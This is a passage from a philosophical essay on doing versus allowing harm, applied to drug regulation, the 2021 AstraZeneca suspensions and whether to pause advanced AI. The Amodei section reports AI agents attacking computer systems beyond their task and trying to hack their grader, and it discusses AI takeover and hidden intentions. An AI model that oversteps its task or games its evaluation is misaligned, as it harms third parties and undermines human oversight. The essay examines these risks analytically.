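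The main conclusion is more secure because it needs only the premise that an untreated fatal disease is worse than an untreated mild one. It is also compatible with the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Suppose a regulator counts harm from approved drugs double. For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a good drug is then about five times as bad as approving a useless one. In the original calculation, brain cancer has a ratio of about four and a best threshold of about 10%, so even this regulator should use a threshold for pancreatic cancer around four times as loose as the standard one. The FDA has programmes that review drugs for serious diseases faster, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in its published descriptions of these programmes that they use a different statistical threshold.

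### The AstraZeneca suspension

In March 2021, European governments had to make this kind of judgment within days. Some people had developed blood clots after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and 17 EU countries had suspended it by 16 March, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* (Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the European Medicines Agency first counted 22 cases of clotting among 3 million vaccinated people, no more than usual. Germany then reported seven cases of a rare clot in the brain among 1.6 million, which was more than usual. On 18 March the agency said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries soon resumed using it. In April the agency listed the rare clots as a side effect.

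A preference for the status quo would have favoured continuing vaccination, which was the existing policy. A preference for inaction would have favoured the same course, since governments had to act to stop vaccination. Their decision to suspend it looks more like a reluctance to cause harm directly, which may also explain why some parents refuse vaccines. Governments also copied one another. The Spectator Australia quotes the head of Italy's medicines agency as calling the suspension political and saying that Italy had followed countries such as Germany and France.

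Faranda and colleagues simulated the epidemic in Italy and France with and without a break in vaccination, assuming 100,000 doses a day in each country. For the harm prevented, they took a deliberately extreme case in which the vaccine causes 6 clots per million doses and all of them are fatal, which comes to 0.6 deaths a day:

| Length of suspension | Extra COVID-19 deaths, Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths, France | Clot deaths prevented in each country, at most |
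|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 | 2 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 | 4 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 | 8 |

These estimates are rough, and the COVID-19 deaths are probably too high. The simulation leaves out other vaccines, which could have replaced some of the missing doses. Doubling the pace of vaccination afterwards would have roughly halved the extra deaths. The Italian figure for a week also implies more than one death for every 1,000 postponed doses. Pugh and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccination had saved 11,700 lives in England by May 2021, after tens of millions of doses, which is far fewer lives saved per dose. But even if the simulated deaths are ten times too high, a week's suspension led to 79 COVID-19 deaths in Italy and 16 in France, and prevented at most 4 deaths in each country.

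The totals combine age groups for which the balance of benefits and risks differed greatly. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, a French study that uses the vaccine's brand name, compared continued use from May to September 2021 with stopping. Among people aged 55 and over, continuing would prevent about 355 deaths from COVID-19 and cause three from clots. Among the youngest adults, the risks could exceed the benefits. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* found a similar pattern in Italy. For people in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent 0.7 deaths for each one it caused, with a plausible range of 0.27 to 2.11. For the other age groups, the benefits clearly exceeded the risks.

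Norway never resumed using the vaccine. By April it had vaccinated many of its oldest people, and few Norwegians were dying of COVID-19. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health calculated that the vaccine was more likely than the disease to kill the people still waiting for a dose, especially younger ones, and that dropping it would delay the programme by about two weeks. Norway's decision is easy to defend on those figures, but it would have been a poor one in a country with a worse epidemic where older people were still unvaccinated.

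The best argument for the March suspensions is their option value. Officials did not yet know how dangerous the clots were or who was most at risk, and evidence that younger adults were at greater risk emerged only in late April. A short suspension protected people while the evidence came in. But that evidence came from people who had already been vaccinated, including many in Britain, which did not suspend the vaccine. For older people, the harm from waiting was also large compared with the value of anything officials were likely to learn. Suspending the vaccine only for the young would probably have been better, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

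Learning about a side effect can also make it less deadly. *FcγRIIa*, a paper on how the clotting disorder develops, reports that the death rate among Australian patients fell from 50% to 5–6% after a campaign taught doctors and the public about symptoms and treatment. The recorded death rate did not fall in the United States after it suspended Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days that April and issued similar advice. Oliver and colleagues report that 5 of 39 patients vaccinated before the suspension died, as did 3 of 15 vaccinated after it, but these numbers are too small to show whether the death rate changed.

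The American figures show the same divide by age. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* that a million doses given to women aged 50 or over would prevent 394 deaths from COVID-19 and cause one case of clotting. In women aged 18 to 49, the same number of doses would prevent six deaths and cause seven cases, most of them not fatal. The government's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume giving the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to all adults, with a warning for younger women. In December, when other vaccines were plentiful, they voted unanimously to prefer those. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was still better than none, but fewer people now had only those two options.

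Critics also feared that suspensions would frighten people away from vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and later resumed with nine that never stopped. In the countries that suspended it, the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower than otherwise expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people in the other nine countries had heard the same news, so the comparison can't show the full effect of the scare. In the United States, MacNeil and colleagues report that willingness to take Johnson & Johnson's vaccine fell from 49% to 19%. However, *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, based on two large surveys, concludes that the suspension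 was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination in general.

### The precautionary principle

Governments that suspended the vaccine often called this a precaution. A well-known version of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread statement, holds that when an activity threatens health or the environment, we should take precautions even before science has fully established the danger. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with the activity.

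The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option, including inaction, carries some risk and is therefore forbidden. Applied to a COVID-19 vaccine, for example, the principle forbids vaccination because the vaccine might cause fatal clots. But it also forbids suspending the vaccine, because more people might die of COVID-19, and vaccinating only some people carries both risks. The principle seems to give clear guidance only when people overlook one of the dangers.

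One reply is to narrow the principle. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of Sunstein's argument, distinguishes the strong principle from a weak one that covers only serious or irreversible damage. The weak principle gives guidance when only one option carries that kind of danger. If a road could run through the last habitat of a rare frog, or around it at greater expense, the principle favours the detour because extinction is irreversible and the expense is merely unwelcome. Arrow and Fisher's theory might favour it too. In a pandemic, however, both vaccinating and waiting can kill people, so both risk irreversible harm. A principle limited to catastrophes has the same weakness whenever each option might lead to one. Applying it then requires weighing how likely and how large each catastrophe is, which makes it more like an ordinary comparison of risks.

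Pugh and colleagues instead propose subtracting a vaccine's expected harm from its expected benefit, rejecting the rule that avoiding harm from the vaccine always comes before any benefit. In their deliberately extreme example, a disease has a 40% chance of killing someone, and the vaccine has a 30% chance of killing them. The vaccine must be at least 75% effective to be worth taking, because 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. A cautious government could require the benefit to exceed the harm by a wide margin.

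This approach avoids Sunstein's objection, since a vaccine either meets the margin or doesn't. The government still has to explain why it would reject a vaccine that does more good than harm. Pugh and colleagues suggest that a vaccine that harmed half its recipients could destroy confidence in vaccination, even if it improved the odds for people in great danger. This risk is a plausible reason to require some margin, though the evidence on uptake suggests that confidence is more resilient than officials tend to assume.

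A defender of the strong principle could also say that it applies to governments' actions but not their omissions. It would then forbid vaccinating but not waiting, and the contradiction would disappear. This defence works only if governments, like individuals, can claim that allowing harm is less serious than causing it.

### Whether governments can merely allow harm

Sunstein and another legal scholar, Adrian Vermeule, denied this in a 2005 article about the death penalty. If each execution deterred several murders, which is far from established, a state that refused to execute murderers would be choosing a policy under which more innocent people die. They argued that the state could not excuse itself by saying that it had merely failed to prevent those deaths. A private person can often stay out of other people's affairs, but a government always has some policy on crime, even when it leaves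 things as they are, because it decides what the law forbids, what the police do and how courts punish.

An objection is that having to choose between acting and not acting doesn't make the two morally equal. Private people also have to choose whether to act, so if the argument rules out the distinction for governments, it seems to rule it out for everyone. Few people would let a state kill a healthy citizen and use the organs to save five others, although a state that refuses is choosing a policy under which the five die. Quinn defends strong rights against interference on the ground that a person's body should not be at the disposal of others, and this seems even more important when the others are a government with an army and prisons.

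Sunstein and Vermeule are more convincing if their claim is only that governments are responsible for deaths they could have prevented. Like a lifeguard, a government has accepted a duty to protect people, and Pugh and colleagues include the harms of excessive caution in that duty. This weaker claim is enough to refute the defence of the strong precautionary principle, which depends on giving deaths from delay no weight at all, rather than just less weight.

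The objection also has little force in drug approval. When a company wants to sell a drug and a dying patient wants to buy it, a regulator who refuses permission is more like someone who holds back a rescuer than like a bystander. If anything, the distinction between doing and allowing harm counts against delay in such a case. Suspending a vaccine that the government bought and distributed is closer to withdrawing help. But the suspension still leaves an older person who would have taken the vaccine worse off, and continuing would not have sacrificed anyone for that person's benefit.

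The objection is strongest when one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit. Pugh and colleagues describe estimates for people in their twenties at a time when few people were catching COVID-19. For every 100,000 who took AstraZeneca's vaccine, 1.1 would develop clots and only 0.8 would avoid intensive care. Vaccinating them could still save lives overall if it stopped them from infecting older people. A government that forced them to accept this risk would be using them to protect others, and the fact that every policy leads to some deaths wouldn't be enough to justify that. Offering them the vaccine with an honest account of the risk is different because they can refuse it, and a ban would stop a young person from taking a small risk to protect a grandparent.

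## The argument that pausing AI is a costly omission

Critics of slow drug approval count the patients who die while a regulator deliberates. Some supporters of rapid AI development count the deaths from an AI pause in the same way. Their argument has four premises:

1. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing.
2. Advanced AI would save many of the people who would otherwise die.
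3. A pause would delay that AI, so some people would die whom it could have saved.
4. Deaths from delay count as much as deaths from acting.

If all four are true, a pause causes deaths, and anyone who proposes one has to show that it would prevent more than it causes. The number of deaths depends on who stops what, and for how long. A single company might stop its largest training runs for a few months, or governments might ban advanced AI worldwide with no end date.

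Whether a pause is an omission also depends on who does it. It is an omission when a company stops training new models, but an action when a government forbids training them, because development would continue if nobody intervened. "Status quo" is ambiguous here too, since it can mean today's world without superintelligence or the course AI companies are already on.

The argument is older than today's AI. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Nick Bostrom calculated that humanity loses an enormous number of future lives for each year it delays advanced technology and the settlement of space. He still concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed. The investor Marc Andreessen reached the opposite conclusion about AI. *Can Humanity Survive AI* describes his view as the belief that AI as capable as people is possible and will bring a golden age of abundance instead of killing everyone.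 Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) says that people will die if AI is slowed, and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people. Bostrom defines both terms loosely because the argument depends little on their exact meanings.

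Critics have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient is alive today but will die without treatment, so refusing the operation isn't safe either. Parents make the mistake Bostrom wants to avoid when they compare vaccinating their child with the child staying healthy, and forget that an unvaccinated child could catch the flu.

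The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30). With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

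(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. It would rise to 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

These figures are based on the person-affecting view and include only people alive today. They compare launching now with never launching, so they provide little evidence for or against a pause. A patient who would accept a 97% risk of dying in surgery rather than go without it should still wait a month for a surgeon who can halve that risk.

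### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. The risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year, so a 10% fall takes it from 50% to 45%. Meanwhile, people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40 a year. If p is the current risk and r is the yearly fall, another year's wait is worthwhile roughly when:

p × r > (1 − p) / 40

The left side is how much safer a launch becomes. The right side is the share of people who die during the year but would have survived a launch. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, both sides equal 2 percentage points, so there is almost nothing to gain by waiting. With a 50% risk, the left side is 5 points and the right side 1.25, so waiting is clearly better. These are some of the best waits in the full model:

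| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now | 99% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
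| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

When safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough. When it hardly improves, waiting achieves little unless the risk is very high. Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but meaningfully.

However, the model's death rate is too high for the near future. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of eight billion people, because most people are still decades from death. At the real rate, safety progress of 10% a year would justify waiting until the risk fell to about 7%, rather than just under 20% as in the model. Using today's death rate somewhat overstates the correction, since the rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. Even so, someone who faces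 a 20% risk should apparently wait for years rather than the eight months the model implies.

Discounting the future also lengthens most waits. Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries ahead, and at a discount rate of 3% a year they count for very little. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because people who discount the future also want the better life sooner.

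Risk aversion is another reason to wait. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining years or die immediately, although the average result is the same as not tossing it. Bostrom allows for this by giving extra years less value the more years a person already has. One version of his model assumes 3% discounting, life that is twice as good after the launch, and safety that improves by 10% a year. In that version, risk aversion lengthens the best wait from nothing to 1.1 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 6.7 to 8.4 years if it is 50%. After 8.4 years, the launch would still have a 21% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom also cites the economist Charles Jones (2024), who finds that the best length of time to run a dangerous but productive AI depends heavily on how fast extra benefits lose their value.

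### A short pause before deployment

Safety research may speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models this as a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. In several of its scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

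Suppose AGI is available now and launching it carries a 20% risk. Pausing for about 16 months cuts the risk to 10.5%, while about 3% of people die at the model's death rate. Pausing for five more years would cut the risk only to about 8%, while about another 12% would die, so the best pause is about 16 months. If AGI is instead five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 9 months for 20%, 16 months for 50% and 2.2 years for 80%.

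At the real death rate, about 4% of people would die during the extra five years. Those years would still not be worth it for someone who puts the initial risk at 20%, because the risk would fall by just over 2 percentage points. They would be worth it for someone who puts it at 50%, because the risk would fall by about 6 points.

The burst of progress is an assumption, though, and that assumption largely determines the answer. Many of the best pauses end exactly when the assumed rate drops, at 3.6 months or 16 months. The calculation gives a good reason to pause late if most safety progress comes late, but it isn't evidence that most progress will come late.

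Bostrom also considers the case where the world can choose how quickly to reach AGI. If AGI is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to skip those five years if possible, pause for 16 months and then launch. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This approach conflicts with proposals to pause now, and it relies on companies and governments to stop when the commercial and military rewards of continuing are greatest.

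Safety tests make a late pause more useful, because people can launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails. This option value disappears if those in charge will launch regardless of the results. In Bostrom's scenarios, tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In one scenario they shorten it by about two years, because people no longer have to be cautious about systems that keep passing.

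### Whether AI would deliver the cures

The second premise, that advanced AI would save many lives, is a forecast about medicine. The Center for Humane Technology's discussion *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer* questions it. Tristan Harris, whose mother died of cancer in 2018, describes the "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster progress might have saved. He doubts that AI can cure cancer, which kills almost 10 million people a year, but accepts that if it can, anyone who slows it down seems to be letting people die.

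Bostrom's formula shows how much depends on this doubt. The table below gives the highest risk of death for everyone at which launching now beats never launching. The undiscounted limits in the first and last rows are Bostrom's, and the others apply the same method to different assumptions:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
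| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | 19% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Without discounting, a small chance of an extremely long life is enough to justify a large risk. Discounting makes the acceptable risk much smaller for someone who thinks radical life extension is unlikely. A better quality of life after the launch would raise the acceptable risk. If life were twice as good, the 19% limit would rise to 60%.

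A delay between superintelligence and its cures matters less. Bostrom doubts that AI slightly short of AGI would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. Treatments that superintelligence discovers could face the same delays. But a ten-year delay would lower the 97% limit only to 96%, because most people would live long enough to benefit.

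A more promising objection is that people may not need superintelligence for the cures. Specialised medical AI could find some of them, so a pause that exempted such systems would lead to far fewer deaths. Bostrom accepts the principle. If people became confident that other research would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, since no more people would die during the wait than now die in ten years. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

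### Pauses that might never end

A pause that never ended would do much more harm than the delay described in the third premise. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in 2023 that a temporary pause could easily become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite ban, meaning one with no fixed end that delays advanced AI by more than ten years.

Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms. But Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out, and bans on human cloning have no end in sight. Barnett thinks an AI pause would probably last indefinitely too if companies had to prove that their systems were safe, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions.

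An indefinite pause would also be hard to enforce. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips about ten times as expensive might delay AI by only a decade. Better algorithms cut the cost of training further. Barnett concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, whose effects on society could outlast it. This is a good reason not to want a very long pause, but it also makes one less likely, because if governments need a police state to keep AI from spreading and don't build one, the pause will end by itself.

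wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, worries about money instead of law. The post argues that AI now advances through growing investment and cheaper computing. Investment depends on momentum, and investors take fright easily, as wolajacy thinks they did in the recent crisis over Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a period when funding dries up, and leave only the slow improvement of chips. For wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

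Even if wolajacy is right about investors, superintelligence might still arrive eventually. Chips would keep improving, which would make it cheaper to start again, and AI research recovered from its winters in the 1970s and 1980s. The post is more convincing as a warning that a pause planned for one year could cause a ten-year delay.

Katja Grace (2026), who wants the public to understand the costs of unchecked AI development, finds the fear of a permanent stop puzzling. *Live disagreements with people around me* compares those who hold it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She adds that those who fear a permanent stop seem to trust today's society to make good decisions much more than they trust future ones.

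How low the chance of a permanent stop has to be depends on what the pause achieves. Take the 16-month pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10.5%. With Bostrom's 40 and 1,400 years, launching now gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years. The pause gives about 1,215 years if it ends on time and 40 if it never ends. If s is the chance that it never ends, pausing is better when:

1,215 × (1 − s) + 40 × s > 1,120, so s < 8%

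With 3% discounting, the limit rises to about 23%. The worry is therefore serious even for someone who thinks a permanent stop is unlikely, as long as they care about the full 1,400 years. Barnett's 10% to 50% can't go directly into this formula, because it covers bans that end after a few decades as well as permanent ones. Grace's reply addresses the fear of a permanent ban better than the concern for people alive today, since 71% of them would die during a 50-year ban at the model's death rate.

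A pause can also include a rule for ending it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop work on more capable models and move its staff to safety research and products. The company would resume training if other companies did not follow, so it could not be left paused forever while its rivals carried on. If the others did follow, someone would still have to decide when they could all resume.

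Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret or military programmes, or let chips and algorithms keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and says that calls for a pause could also help, for example by attracting money to safety research. These risks are a stronger reason to choose the form and timing of a pause carefully than to never have one.

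### Counting future generations

The first premise is about people who are dying now, and Bostrom's 2026 models count nobody else. "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live. If civilisation could flourish for more than a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. On that scale, the deaths during a pause of a few decades are too few to affect the decision.

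Bostrom has not necessarily changed his position between the two papers. In the later one, he says that he leaves out important considerations and does not try to find the best timing overall. Someone who gives future generations even a little weight could accept all of that paper's calculations and still want a much longer pause.

Barnett replies that the 2003 argument depends on several doubtful assumptions: that living people are replaceable, that the distant future deserves full weight, that two settled galaxies are twice as good as one, and that civilisation would be just as valuable after a long delay. Barnett finds the last assumption odd in people who worry about AI with the wrong values, since human values could also change a great deal in a million years.

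*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that Bostrom's 2003 argument does not apply to AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity could continue it and spread through space. On this view, an AI takeover would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive today but not an astronomical loss.

That conclusion follows only if a civilisation of AIs would be about as good as a human one. The AIs might not be conscious, or might not care about anything worthwhile. Suppose their civilisation has a 10% chance of being worthless and would otherwise be as good as ours. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then justify a delay of over a million years instead of 10 million, which is still far longer than any pause would need to be. Barnett replies that an AI civilisation could also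 turn out better than ours, so the two possibilities might cancel out. But nobody has good evidence that they do, and a takeover would be very hard to undo.

### Whose deaths a pause would cause

Defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm deny the fourth premise, that deaths from delay deserve equal weight. They could say that a company that stops training models merely allows people to die of diseases it did not cause. A government ban is harder to defend this way because, like refusing to approve a drug, it holds back a rescuer. However, the comparison assumes that the rescuer endangers nobody else.

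The distinction affects how long a pause is justified more than whether it has a downside. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, counting deaths from delay half as much justifies waiting until the risk falls to about 11% instead of 20%. Starting from a 50% risk, that means waiting about 14 years instead of nine. Andreessen's word "murder" goes much further than the premise requires. Two deaths can be equally bad without the people responsible being equally to blame, and supporters of a pause are trying to prevent deaths.

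Delay also harms some people more than others. Older and sicker people are less likely to survive a pause, and people with hard lives have less to lose if a launch goes wrong. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch. The view that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life favours a later one, because the young then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently still valued their time.

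People who might benefit from faster cures don't always want AI to go faster. The computer scientist Emma Pierson learned at 20 of carrying a mutation that brings a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and hoped to use AI to detect cancer. Pierson's June 2026 essay in The Atlantic is titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. That choice is compatible with Bostrom's models, since someone in their mid-thirties may have decades to lose if a launch goes wrong and can wait for a safer one. Pierson's willingness to take a personal risk doesn't settle what a patient with six months to live, who can't wait, would choose.

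## The argument that building advanced AI is a wrongful risk

Surgeons need a patient's consent, even for an operation that would probably add years to the patient's life. If building superintelligence is like heart surgery, as Bostrom suggests, it is an operation on eight billion people, and nobody has asked most of them. Many critics of AI companies make this objection. It runs:

1. Building advanced AI is something companies do, not something they merely allow.
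2. It exposes everyone to a risk of death.
3. Most people have not consented to that risk.
4. A chance of benefit does not make it permissible to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent.

If all four are true, building advanced AI is wrong, even if it would probably turn out well.

The fourth premise is plausible only for serious risks, since everyone who drives endangers pedestrians without asking them. Many experts think AI poses a much larger risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity.

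### Certain death, public consent and blissful machines

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so a system can end up with aims that nobody chose and pursue them in ways that harm humanity. If they are right, the argument that building advanced AI is wrongful hardly depends on its premises about acts and consent. Launching would be unjustified even under Bostrom's simplest model, in which a risk of up to 97% is acceptable. Few researchers are so certain, and the AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, calls the book's thesis extremely incorrect.

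In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and until there was strong public support. The first condition concerns the size of the risk and the second concerns consent, so a company that had proved its system safe would still have to wait for strong public support.

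Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, is more concerned with what people inside the companies believe. Utilitarians think we should produce as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a sympathetic forum post, says Hendrycks also blames, to a lesser extent, accelerationism, the wish to advance technology as fast as possible.

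The patient in Bostrom's surgery takes the risk and gets the benefit, but in the plan Hendrycks describes, living people take the risk and AIs get the benefit. That is closer to killing a patient for their organs, so Quinn's case for authority over one's own body counts more strongly against the plan than against the surgery. A utilitarian could reply that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute a moral theory, since slave owners also found impartial concern for others unwelcome. But people can care about everyone and still object to replacing humanity, just as Job could love his new children and still wish that the first ten had lived.

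The surgery comparison also leaves out conflicts between living people. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone another 100 healthy years. Someone aged 20 with 60 years left gains on average only if the risk of death is below 1 − 60/100 = 40%. For someone aged 80 with 8 years left, the limit is 92%. A launch with a 50% risk would therefore sacrifice the younger person's prospects to improve the older person's.

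### Imposing a risk and the size of the risk

Lack of consent can't support the argument by itself, because most people have not consented to a pause either. A cancer patient could complain that nobody asked her before delaying a cure. To explain why a company needs permission to build AI but not to stop building it, critics have to rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and say that exposing people to a new danger is worse than leaving them exposed to an old one.

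Some objections do not depend on such a distinction. Roughly 0.8% of people die each year. Even if AI would have saved all of them, a one-year pause that cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.8 percentage points would save more lives in expectation than it lost. This calculation counts deaths from delay in full and leaves out future generations.

Swapping the act and the omission can help tell the two kinds of objection apart. Suppose AI systems were already improving by themselves and would become superintelligent next year unless somebody switched them off, with the same risks and benefits as in the real case. Someone who objects only to the size of the risk should be just as keen to switch the systems off as they are to stop companies building them. Someone who objects to companies imposing the risk might feel less strongly, because nobody would be imposing it.

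| Claim | Does it need the distinction? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | No |
| Regulating AI too little would cost far more than regulating it too much (Grace) | No |
| Nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support (the 2025 statement) | Yes, if delay would also cost lives |
| Companies should not risk human extinction to create blissful AIs (Hendrycks) | Only if the AIs' lives would be valuable enough to justify the risk |

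Public arguments often combine both kinds of claim. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". "Gambling" refers to the size of the risk, and "our lives" to who bears it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the objection in its title and also asks why society gives private companies so much power over its future, a question that would remain even if the risk were much smaller.

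### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless.

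Two developments had persuaded Amodei that companies needed to slow down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

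The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training.

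Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. He compares studying AI's dangers on the models of that period to studying human psychology on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If two years cut the risk from 10% to 5%, they would save an expected 400 million lives, compared with at most about 124 million deaths from the delay. This argument for slowing down depends on the size of the risk and would hold for someone who sees no moral difference between acts and omissions.

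Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company that was winning had suggested it. Goertzel went further, calling the slowdown "precalculatedly abortive", meaning planned to fail. In reply to such suspicions, Alexander says that many company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the industry are just as worried.

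Other critics wanted no slowdown at all, including Kumar (2026) in TIME's *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*. President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", as reported in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. If each country believes a slowdown would give the other an advantage, an agreement will be hard to reach, but at least one of them must be wrong.

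At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His argument is a fair objection to treating the risk as a fixed number, but it doesn't answer the complaint that developers need people's consent to put them at risk, however careful they are.

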